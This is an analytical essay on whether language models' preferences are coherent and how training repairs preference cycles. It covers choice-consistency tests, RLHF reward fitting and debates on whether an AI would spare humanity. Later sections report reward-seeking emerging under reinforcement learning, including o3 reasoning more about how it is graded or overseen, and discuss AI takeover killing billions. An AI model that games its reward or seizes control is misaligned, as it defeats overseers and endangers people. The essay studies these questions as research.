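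Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed the mildest test, which required a single ranking to agree with every majority preference in the set. Random majorities among seven options would fit a single ranking only about 0.24% of the time. Only eight sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

GPT-5.2 passed the mild test on ten sets and DeepSeek on nine, so their preferences were about equally consistent in direction. But GPT-5.2 passed the strict test on six sets and DeepSeek on none. Single sampled answers from DeepSeek would probably form more cycles, so a cycle rate could make DeepSeek look much less coherent than GPT-5.2.

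A third test was whether any mixture of orderings could produce the probabilities, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. A Thurstonian model, even one with separate variances, is a special case of such a mixture, so it could not exactly reproduce the other 47. The counts don't show how close those sets were to passing, so a Thurstonian model might still approximate some of them well.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons, and almost inverted the ranking in one of Grok's sets. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the mild test and the mixture test, with nearly identical rankings. Gemini had failed the mixture test on every individual set but passed it on its averages. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings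 from individual sets.

Averaging can create an ordering that the model never followed in any one condition. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders in which a pair of options can be presented, but keep the outcomes the same. Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different examples of each violation. The moral judgments came from models that could not reason before answering, and five models are too few to establish a trend with capability.

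### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested a different kind of coherence in *Incoherent Values?* If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should still prefer A after A improves. They took outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They call the resulting seven steps a value ladder. In one example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

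Another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the steps were in a clear order and varied only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, using 20 trials per comparison. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder option as it improved, and a curve passed if it never fell.

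When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, partly because the researchers kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 could order reliably. But only 59.5% of the curves comparing a ladder's steps with a fixed alternative passed. In one failure, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose human happiness over saving an alligator from death less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

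The researchers tested six models both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

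Reasoning helped five of the six models. The gains were large for the three GPT-5.4 models and small for Opus and Nemotron, while GLM's score fell by nearly nine percentage points. Most of the evidence that reasoning improves coherence therefore comes from the GPT-5.4 models.

### How strict is the ladder test?

A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps, even slightly. The researchers also fitted two curves to each set of seven points, one that never falls and one that never rises, and kept the better fit, which explained 93.2% of the variation on average. This suggests that many curves moved in one direction apart from small reversals, although for some that direction may have been down.

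A fall is a preference cycle only if the share of choices favoring a step drops from above one half to below it, so the slides overstate when they describe every fall as a cycle. Suppose a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth in a direct comparison, but chooses the fourth over an alternative 95% of the time and the fifth over the same alternative 90% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but the majority preferences still fit a single order. The 59.5% figure is therefore not comparable with the cycle rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found.

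If the 20 trials were independent random draws, the test would also fail many consistent agents. Suppose an agent's true probability of choosing the ladder option rises from 35% to 65% in six steps of five points. With 20 draws at each of the seven levels, the observed share would drop from one level to the next about 32% of the time. The first and second levels, the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth all use separate trials, so the chance of no drop in any of these three pairs is about 0.68³, or 31%, and the chance that the whole curve passes is even lower.

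But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so repeating a question in the same order should usually produce the same answer. The 20 trials then give little more information than one answer for each order, and most shares should be close to 0, one half or 1. A model with a stable utility function and a constant bias towards the first option would still pass this test. As the ladder option improved, the model would switch to it once in each order, and the option's share would rise from 0 to one half and then to 1. Sampling noise is therefore a weaker explanation for the failures than the first calculation suggests. Many of them probably reflect real differences in how a model responds to different wordings, although answers to very close comparisons can still vary from run to run.

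The repeated answers are also a problem for the researchers' test for a rising trend in each curve. The researchers found a statistically significant trend in 77.2% of cases, but the test counts each of the 20 trials as separate evidence. If most trials are repeats, the curves contain much less evidence than the test counts.

The measure can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that chose the alternative at every step would score 100% without responding to the improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, 58.0%, and its average curve was notably flat. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3% of the time, yet 86.1% of its curves had a significant upward trend. Ranking the models by sensitivity to improvement would give a very different order.

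The average also includes GLM-4.5 Base, which has had its initial training on text but no training as an assistant. It passed 10.1% of the time, and the researchers scored it from its answer probabilities instead of repeated answers. Leaving it out raises the average to 62.8%.

Scores varied widely by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of curves about life and species but only 43% of those about religion and 39% about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. But the final set contains only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a single awkwardly worded ladder could account for much of the difference.

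The ladder results are compatible with the fall in cycle rates. A model can rank 500 unrelated outcomes fairly consistently and still respond erratically when one of them changes slightly. In a random set of three outcomes, the options are usually far apart in utility, so the model is unlikely to produce a cycle. A ladder contains seven similar options, so small effects of wording matter more. The results do undermine the idea that a good fit to one set of outcomes shows how a model will treat slightly different ones.

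### Do fitted utilities predict behaviour?

If fitted utilities describe what a model values, they should help predict what it does outside the original choices. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by checking whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They used the seven models for which fitted utilities had predicted choices with 94.4% accuracy.

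Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking for half the pieces and from the bottom third for the rest. Three AI judges then compared matched pairs of pieces without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

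The judges preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility had no more effect than smaller ones, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

The models could have done better work. When the prompt urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, and the benefit was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Work from models told they were "world-class" beat work from models told they were "skilled" 61.2% of the time. The promised outcomes also had some effect. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the models' work beat work with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid,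 so this drop may reflect that training more than the models' fitted utilities.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks, but it leaves open whether the utilities predict other behavior. They describe a separate study in which Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues' open-ended questions also called for choices, and the utilities predicted the answers to some extent. So far, fitted utilities have predicted what a model picks or recommends better than how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman could not test the most advanced models because of cost, and they note that later models might behave differently.

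Utilities fitted to decisions within a single field may predict behaviour better. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical diagnosis with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They first asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition, then separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision.

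Asking for the probability is essential because the same diagnosis can reflect different values if the model's beliefs differ. Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 20%. Diagnosing illness then has an expected loss of 0.8 times the loss from a false alarm, and diagnosing health has an expected loss of 0.2 times the loss from a missed illness. If the model minimises expected loss and diagnoses illness, it must treat a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it had put the chance at 50%, the same diagnosis would show only that it treats a missed illness as at least as bad as a false alarm.

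Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions, then checked how often the decisions were the best ones given those costs and the model's stated beliefs. They describe the models' consistency as substantial but imperfect. The estimated costs predicted the models' decisions much better than the costs the models reported. None of the models reported its own costs accurately, and all of them had difficulty adopting different costs specified in a prompt.

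## Do these fits describe how an AI system becomes more coherent?

There is no good evidence that these fits describe how an AI system becomes more coherent. A Bradley–Terry fit or a Kemeny ranking summarises choices an agent has already made, whereas an agent that becomes more coherent starts to choose differently. Developers do use Bradley–Terry fits in training, when they build reward models from people's comparisons, but those fits repair the people's choices, not the model's. Several other mechanisms could make a model more coherent, and their effect on a weak preference often differs from that of the fits.

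### Summary and process

Suppose we measure the invented agent's choices at one point in its training and again later, and find that Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the later choices exactly. Any of these three later agents would pass that test:

| Preference | Earlier choices | Later agent 1 | Later agent 2 | Later agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| B over C | 80% | 55% | 80% | 8% |
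| C over A | 55% | 30% | 3% | 55% |

Agent 1 changed exactly as a Bradley–Terry fit to the earlier choices would predict. Agent 2 kept both strong preferences and reversed the weak one, as a Kemeny ranking would. Agent 3 kept the weak preference and reversed the 80% one. Each agent's later choices can be fitted perfectly by a utility function, so we can't tell from a good fit how the agent came to make those choices, or even whether it ever had a cycle.

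Representation theorems don't describe how an agent with a cycle would become coherent either. They state the condition under which a utility function exists, and all six orderings of A, B and C meet it. *Incoherent Values?* notes that philosophers often argue that such representations are easy to obtain. When Chawla and colleagues describe mixtures of orderings, they mean only that a language model's choices look as if several orderings had produced them. They propose no mechanism inside the model.

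The argument that cycles cost money explains why training that rewards profit should remove a costly cycle, but not why it would break the cycle at its weakest preference. The stamp collector who loses thirty cents on each circuit can stop the loss by reversing any one of her three preferences, so profit gives her no reason to choose the weakest. The argument also gives no reason to expect training to remove a cycle that never lowers the model's reward, and few training tasks would penalize a model for a cycle among hypothetical outcomes.

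The studies that link coherence to capability mostly compare different models rather than successive stages of one model. For example, different companies trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 405B on different data, so the larger model can't have become coherent by repairing the smaller one's preference cycles.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does compare individual models before and after a change. The researchers trained chat models on synthetic documents that portrayed an alternative reality, and measured the average strength of their fitted preferences on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 65.3 to 33.4 for Qwen3-14B and from 84.8 to 41.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. It fell less, to 44.5 and 73.3, when they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model. Further training can therefore weaken a model's preferences.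 But an average over all pairs doesn't show whether any cycle formed or disappeared, so we can't tell from these results whether a fit would have predicted the changes.

### Reward models as repair

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case in which a Bradley–Terry fit changes how a model behaves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. They then collect people's comparisons of pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to score responses so that the differences in score match the comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

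The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it performs the projection that Pukdee and colleagues describe. Suppose human raters compare three responses, A, B and C, and their pooled choices match the invented agent's. If the reward model is flexible enough to reach the best fit, it assigns rewards of 0.84 to A, 0.21 to B and 0 to C, even though the raters preferred C to A 55% of the time.

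The third stage maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its starting version, known as the reference. The best possible policy gives response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the reference's probability of producing y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-odds of producing A instead of C are therefore the reference's log-odds plus (r(A) − r(C))/β. Halving β doubles the effect of every difference in reward.

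If the reference produces the three responses equally often, the trained model produces them with these probabilities:

| β | A | B | C | Odds of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 27% | 22% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 19% | 13% | 5.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 4% | 1% | 66 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 4,300 to 1 |

A weaker penalty magnifies the effect of small differences in reward in the same way. The gap between B and C is only 0.21, which makes B 1.2 times as likely as C when β is 1, 8 times as likely when β is 0.1, and about 35,000 times as likely when β is 0.02. With a weak enough penalty, the difference in reward also outweighs the reference model's tendency to produce one response more often. If the reference model had produced C 100 times as often as B, the trained model would still produce B more often once β fell below about 0.045. With no penalty, the best policy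 always produces the response with the highest reward, however narrow its lead. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse and report that it most affects groups under-represented among the raters.

Training can therefore undo the flattening that the fit caused. When β is about 0.29, the trained model produces A nine times as often as B, which matches the raters' 90% preference. But no value of β restores the raters' slight preference for C over A, which the fit reversed, because lowering β to weaken the penalty only makes the model favour A more.

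Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. This method keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but replaces a response's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If training reaches the optimum, a cycle in the comparisons has the same effect as it does with a reward model.

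The amount of repair depends on the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can reproduce the comparisons exactly if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, such as one generator of good responses and another of bad ones. The fit then has no cycle to remove, but the reward can still be wrong. Xing points out that a systematic taste for concise answers or familiar formats can fit a single scale perfectly. Such a taste enters the reward without creating a cycle, and it reverses the ranking of any pair in which it outweighs the difference in merit that the raters noticed.

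Reward modelling is a case of preference repair, but it is a poor model of how an AI system's own preferences become coherent, because the inconsistent choices it starts from are the raters'. The language model may have had cycles of its own when asked to compare outcomes, but the procedure doesn't test for them. Producing a response also differs from choosing between two, so a model that almost always writes A might still pick C when shown both.

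A closer match would be a model that compared its own answers and was then trained on a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to those comparisons. Even then, training would directly change what the model writes, and would change its comparisons only if the effect carried over to them.

### Sharpening an existing order

Training might simply strengthen the preferences a model already has. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours a model learned in pretraining. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviours that start out ahead gain the most.

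In its simplest form, sharpening multiplies the log-odds of every preference by the same number. If that number is 5, the invented agent's preference for C over A rises from 55% to 73%, and its other two preferences rise above 99%. Sharpening therefore strengthens the weak preference, whereas the Bradley–Terry and Kemeny repairs both reverse it.

Sharpening also leaves the cycle in place. If we asked the agent once about each pair, sharpening would raise the chance that its answers form a cycle from 41% to 73%. Sharpening reduces cycles only among options that the agent already ranks consistently, where the cycles came from weak preferences. It could explain part of the fall in cycle rates among more capable models, but not the disappearance of a majority cycle.

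### Selecting one persona or ordering

A pretrained model has learned from text by millions of people with incompatible values. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it therefore holds many perspectives, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Post-training might make the model coherent by selecting one of these perspectives. *Persona cartography* mentions a similar idea, the persona selection model, as a reason to think that a model's persona affects its alignment.

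No mixture of orderings reproduces the invented agent's choices exactly, but the closest one ranks the options A, B, C 56% of the time, C, A, B 29% of the time and B, C, A 16% of the time. If training selects the first ordering, the weak preference for C over A reverses, as it does in a Kemeny ranking. If training selects either of the others, the preference for C over A becomes firm and a stronger preference reverses. Whether a weak preference survives therefore depends on whether it belongs to the ordering that training selects. Preferences from the same ordering should also change together, even when they concern unrelated options.

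An experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) suggests that the selection can be largely due to chance. Zhong had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answer questions, mostly about itself, and then rate each answer from 0 to 9. The rating served as the reward. Zhong did 60 training runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the rating, all starting from the same model and using the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models all differed somewhat, though most were largely self-consistent. One became a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another produced hyphenated word salad.

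A Kemeny ranking or Bradley–Terry fit of the starting model's choices gives the same prediction for every run, so it could not have predicted such different results. Zhong's work did not test for preference cycles, and Zhong describes it as mostly a toy project. Ordinary post-training uses a much more specific reward and might produce more uniform results.

If post-training does select an ordering, it doesn't have to select one for every subject. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes, and Chawla and colleagues conclude that alignment training doesn't simply remove disagreements of taste. There is little other evidence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the effects of character training, which shapes a model's personality, as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

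### Reasoning before choosing

A model can also become more consistent without a change to its weights. If it reasons before answering, it may find a rule, such as choosing whichever outcome saves more lives, and apply it to every pair. *Incoherent Values?* found that reasoning improved consistency for most of the models it tested. If the improvement comes from applying such a rule, the cycle should return when reasoning is switched off.

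Xing's model of limited attention shows why the strength of a preference is a poor guide to whether reasoning will reverse it. Suppose A is worth 2 more than C, but the agent gives the difference an attention of only 0.1 and has a default of −0.4, which favors C. It then chooses C 55% of the time. If reasoning raises attention to 1.5, the log-odds of choosing A become 1.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 2.6, and the agent chooses A 93% of the time. An agent that values A and C equally and has a default of −0.2 also chooses C 55% of the time, but the same increase in attention doesn't change its choices.

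### Spreading strategies that earn reward

Reinforcement learning can change a preference that isn't part of the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 when a response shows a trait and 0 when it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response. The step changes the trait's frequency by the covariance of ω and s.

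We can treat choosing C over A as a trait with probability p. The covariance is then

p(1 − p) × (average ω when the agent chooses C − average ω when it chooses A).

If the difference in brackets is 0.2, a 55% preference rises by 5 percentage points and a 90% preference by only 1.8. Weak preferences therefore change most in probability, in whichever direction the reward pushes them, whether or not they belong to a cycle.

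Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They tracked how far changing a wrong hint pulled the model's answers towards it. Estimates from the equation closely followed the measured changes over 100 training steps, which shows that these pressures can be measured accurately from samples. But the equation holds by definition, and computing ω requires the model's probabilities after each step, so the match is not a forecast of which traits will spread.

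Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces another framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when those pressures favour reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about how to earn reward. A system can attempt each task with or without such reasoning, and each approach improves with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective and the alternative doesn't improve too fast, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. With many tasks, practice on one also helps on others. If reward-seeking is more effective on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, it can take over once training is diverse enough, even if it starts out rare. The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are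 unrealistic.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or overseen. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a related effect, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

A general strategy of this kind could make preferences coherent by outweighing the original ones. Suppose the invented agent comes to expect grades of 0 for choosing A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and each point of difference adds 3 to its log-odds of choosing the option with the higher expected grade. Its log-odds become 0.20 + 6 = 6.20 for C over A, −1.39 + 3 = 1.61 for C over B, and −2.20 + 3 = 0.80 for B over A. The cycle is gone, but the agent now ranks the options C, B, A, the reverse of the Kemeny ranking.

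### How people revise inconsistent choices

People sometimes repair their own choices when someone points out a conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, the experimenters let them reconsider, and many people revised their choices to satisfy the axiom.

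This shows that people often want to be consistent, but the fits can't predict which choice a person will change without more information. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A once each, the three preferences look equally strong, so none of the methods singles one out. An experimenter would have to ask about each pair many times before showing the person the cycle.

If people then mostly changed the choice they had made least reliably, Kemeny's rule would predict their revisions. A Bradley–Terry fit would predict them only if people also became less reliable about the other two pairs, and it seems odd that thinking harder would have that effect.

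People might also revise their preferences for reasons that aren't in the counts. On seeing the cycle, Tversky's employer might decide that small gaps in intelligence matter after all and rank the applicants Z, Y, X. That ranking reverses both of the firm preferences based on experience, although reversing one would have been enough to break the cycle.

### A test across checkpoints

The decisive test would follow one model through training. Researchers would measure its choices at one checkpoint, use each method to predict which preferences would change, and compare the predictions with the model's choices at later checkpoints. Olmo 3 would be a good subject because its developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and because Chawla and colleagues found some of the largest violations of strong stochastic transitivity in Olmo 3 7B.

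The test should focus on cases where the methods disagree. For the version of the invented agent that chooses B over C in only 14 trials, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts two reversals and the Kemeny ranking predicts one. In Xing's example without a cycle, only the Bradley–Terry fit predicts a reversal.

Weak preferences that aren't part of any cycle would serve as a control. If training repairs cycles, a 55% preference that completes a cycle should reverse more often than a 55% preference that doesn't. If both reverse equally often, the cycle probably doesn't cause the reversals.

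Sampling noise could easily produce a false result. With only 20 trials per pair, a stable 55% preference often produces the wrong majority, so some cycles would vanish at the next checkpoint even if training had changed nothing. Researchers should use one set of trials to find the cycles and a fresh set to measure them. They would need about 400 trials on a pair for a 55% preference to be two standard errors from 50%. That is feasible, since *Incoherent Values?* used about 420,000 questions per model. With an open model that answers without reasoning, they could also read the choice probabilities directly.

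The direction and strength of preferences need separate scores. Suppose that, at the later checkpoint, the agent still chooses A over B in 18 of 20 trials and B over C in 16, but now chooses C over A in only six. The Bradley–Terry fit predicted all three directions correctly. But when scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the new choices, the fit gets −34.7, worse than the −31.3 for a prediction of no change, because it predicted that the two strong preferences would weaken. Kemeny's rule predicts only directions, so scoring it on strength would require an extra assumption.

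A method should also do better than simple alternatives. One alternative multiplies all the log-odds by the same number, as in sharpening. Another extends each preference's trend from earlier checkpoints, and it could be hard to beat. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports experiments on 13 models and 10 training algorithms in which an early stretch of training was enough to extrapolate the final change in a model's parameters.

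Researchers should repeat the training from the same starting checkpoint with different random seeds. If training selects a persona, different runs might reverse different preferences. If they do, no method that uses only the starting choices can predict the reversals in every run.

Researchers could also train the model to choose A over B more reliably, then check whether its choices between C and A change. Raising the preference for A over B from 90% to 95% lowers the Bradley–Terry prediction for C over A only from 30% to 29%, and leaves the Kemeny ranking unchanged. A large shift in the choices it wasn't trained on would be evidence that the model adjusts its preferences to fit one another, but by a process that neither method describes.

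## Would a small concern for human welfare survive the repair?

A small concern for human welfare would survive if it adds a little to the utility of every outcome that is better for people. Such a concern never makes choices inconsistent, so repairing inconsistencies does not require removing it. The concern is less likely to survive if the AI acts on it only when little else is at stake. This pattern can create preference cycles, and a Bradley–Terry fit may then reverse the choices that favoured people. Most of the published dispute is instead about whether an AI would care about people in the first place.

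### What would it cost to spare humanity?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a powerful AI with no interest in people would kill them. It could use the energy in sunlight and living things, and people might otherwise build a rival to it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether the AI killed everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that on many things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in.

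Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, uses a similar number to argue the other side. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky specifies that he means money for goals in which Arnault has no interest. His argument is therefore about an AI that gives human welfare no weight, while Christiano's is about one that gives it a tiny positive weight, so both can be right.

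Christiano and Soares disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans. Christiano points out that humans, our only example of smart minds, care slightly about much weaker creatures. He also thinks that preferences form messily, which gives an AI many chances to pick up at least one kind preference. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it reflects and grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

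Soares and Yudkowsky add another objection on the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI might care about "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Christiano finds this unconvincing. In the discussion of Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that most people trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated their help, and would try something else.

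A slight preference could also be hostile. Another participant asked why an AI that was slightly kind wouldn't also be slightly cruel. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and said he was disputing only the claim that it would be indifferent. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives similar estimates, with about half of people dying on average and a 25% chance of extinction.

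These disagreements are about what an AI would value. An AI with any of these values, including a love of nematodes, could rank every outcome without cycles.

### A concern that adds to every score

Suppose the log-odds of an AI's choices equal differences in

utility = 5 × main goal + 0.1 × welfare.

Each outcome's utility is a single number, so preferences based on utility can't form a cycle. With enough trials, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers these utilities, and a Kemeny ranking keeps every preference. The AI gives welfare a weight of 0.1 and its main goal a weight of 5, so welfare changes its preference only if the outcomes differ by less than 0.02 units in the main goal for each unit they differ in welfare.

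A small concern for human welfare can survive the repair even if the AI's other preferences are cyclic. Suppose one of the invented agent's three options, C, becomes one unit better for people, which raises the log-odds of choosing C over A and over B by 0.1 each. The two changes cancel around the loop, so the cyclic part stays the same and the log-odds projection adds exactly 0.1 to C's score relative to the others. The Bradley–Terry fit reflects most of the change, narrowing the gap between B and C by 0.08. The Kemeny ranking remains A, B, C despite the improvement.

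To apply this to Yudkowsky's example, let one unit of the main goal be everything the AI could achieve with the Sun's whole output, and assume that achievement is proportional to energy. Let one unit of welfare be the difference between humanity surviving and dying out. Leaving Earth its sunlight lowers the AI's utility by 5 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, through the main goal and raises it by 0.1 through welfare. A welfare weight 44 million times smaller would still offset the loss.

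The outcome depends on how the AI chooses as well as on its weights. If the log-odds difference in favor of sparing humanity is 0.1, an AI whose choices stayed this noisy would spare humanity 52.5% of the time, which looks like indifference. If the AI became decisive enough to always take the option with the highest utility, the same small concern would lead it to spare humanity every time.

Sparing humanity could also require giving up much more than a billionth of the AI's main goal. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between AIs, in which moving a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of everything. With the weights above, the AI would give up at most 2% of its main goal to save humanity, so it would let people die if saving them took 10%, even though its concern for them remained intact.

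Other small concerns can also outweigh the concern for welfare. If Anyone Builds It compares an AI that wants to preserve people with conservationists who would edit parasites out of nature if they could. Suppose the AI puts a weight of 0.1 on human welfare and 0.3 on people being predictable. Leaving people alone gives one unit of welfare and no predictability, for a utility of 0.1. Editing them might give 0.2 units of welfare and one of predictability, for a utility of 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.32, so the AI prefers to edit them. Its preferences are consistent and its welfare term has kept its full weight, but the people might consider the result as bad as death.

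Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would want all the sunlight depends on a minor term surviving in its utility function. If training produces a utility function with a hundred terms, he expects that more energy could always satisfy at least one of them a little better. Once the AI has satisfied its other goals, that term is enough to make it enclose the Sun. A concern for people could become decisive in the same way, but only if it was one of the hundred terms and matched what people actually want.

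### Would the concern survive reflection?

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to discussing consistency when they describe how an AI would revise its own values. In the supplement's *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they argue that an AI would resolve its inner conflicts using whatever preferences it already had. For example, a curious AI might realise that it could calculate the value of new information instead of relying on an impulse to explore. If it had no fondness for the impulse, it would remove it. They think an AI could remove early traces of kindness in the same way.

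But they also argue that an AI that wanted to bake 300-metre-tall cheesecakes would see no reason to stop wanting to, because wanting them leads to more cheesecakes. The same reasoning protects a small welfare term. Deleting it would put human welfare at risk and gain almost nothing, as judged by the AI's current utility function. The curiosity argument works against a habit that the AI doesn't value for its own sake, but it is much weaker against something the AI already counts as part of a good outcome, however small the weight.

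Commenters on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* had a similar argument. One expected reflection to change whom an AI is kind to. The AI might decide that people who happen to exist deserve no more consideration than better minds it could create, and replace them. Another answered that an AI with any kindness would steer its reflection towards something recognisably kind. The first replied that the process could seem fine to the AI at every step and still horrify us. Consistency can't settle the disagreement, because an AI could consistently care about existing people or about possible ones.

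### A concern that acts by a threshold

Now suppose the AI gives welfare no fixed weight. It picks the plan that does better on its main goal unless the two plans are close on that goal, in which case it ignores the difference and leans towards the one that is better for people. This is the threshold rule Tversky studied, with welfare as the second attribute.

Plans 1, 2 and 3 get steadily better for the main goal and worse for people. The AI chooses plan 1 over 2, and 2 over 3, 60% of the time each, because of welfare. It chooses 3 over 1 95% of the time, because of the main goal. The Borda totals are 0.65 for plan 1, 1.00 for plan 2 and 1.35 for plan 3, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them 3, 2, 1:

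| Preference | Reason | Observed | Fitted | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | welfare | 60% | 38% | reversed |
| 2 over 3 | welfare | 60% | 38% | reversed |
| 3 over 1 | main goal | 95% | 73% | flattened |

The fitted utilities rise with the main goal and fall with welfare at every step. No one could tell from these utilities alone that the AI had ever favoured people.

This would happen even if the AI's concern were strong. The fit reverses both welfare preferences whenever they are weaker than the cycle's average, which here means below 95%. An AI that chose the more humane of two close plans 90% of the time would still end up with the order 3, 2, 1.

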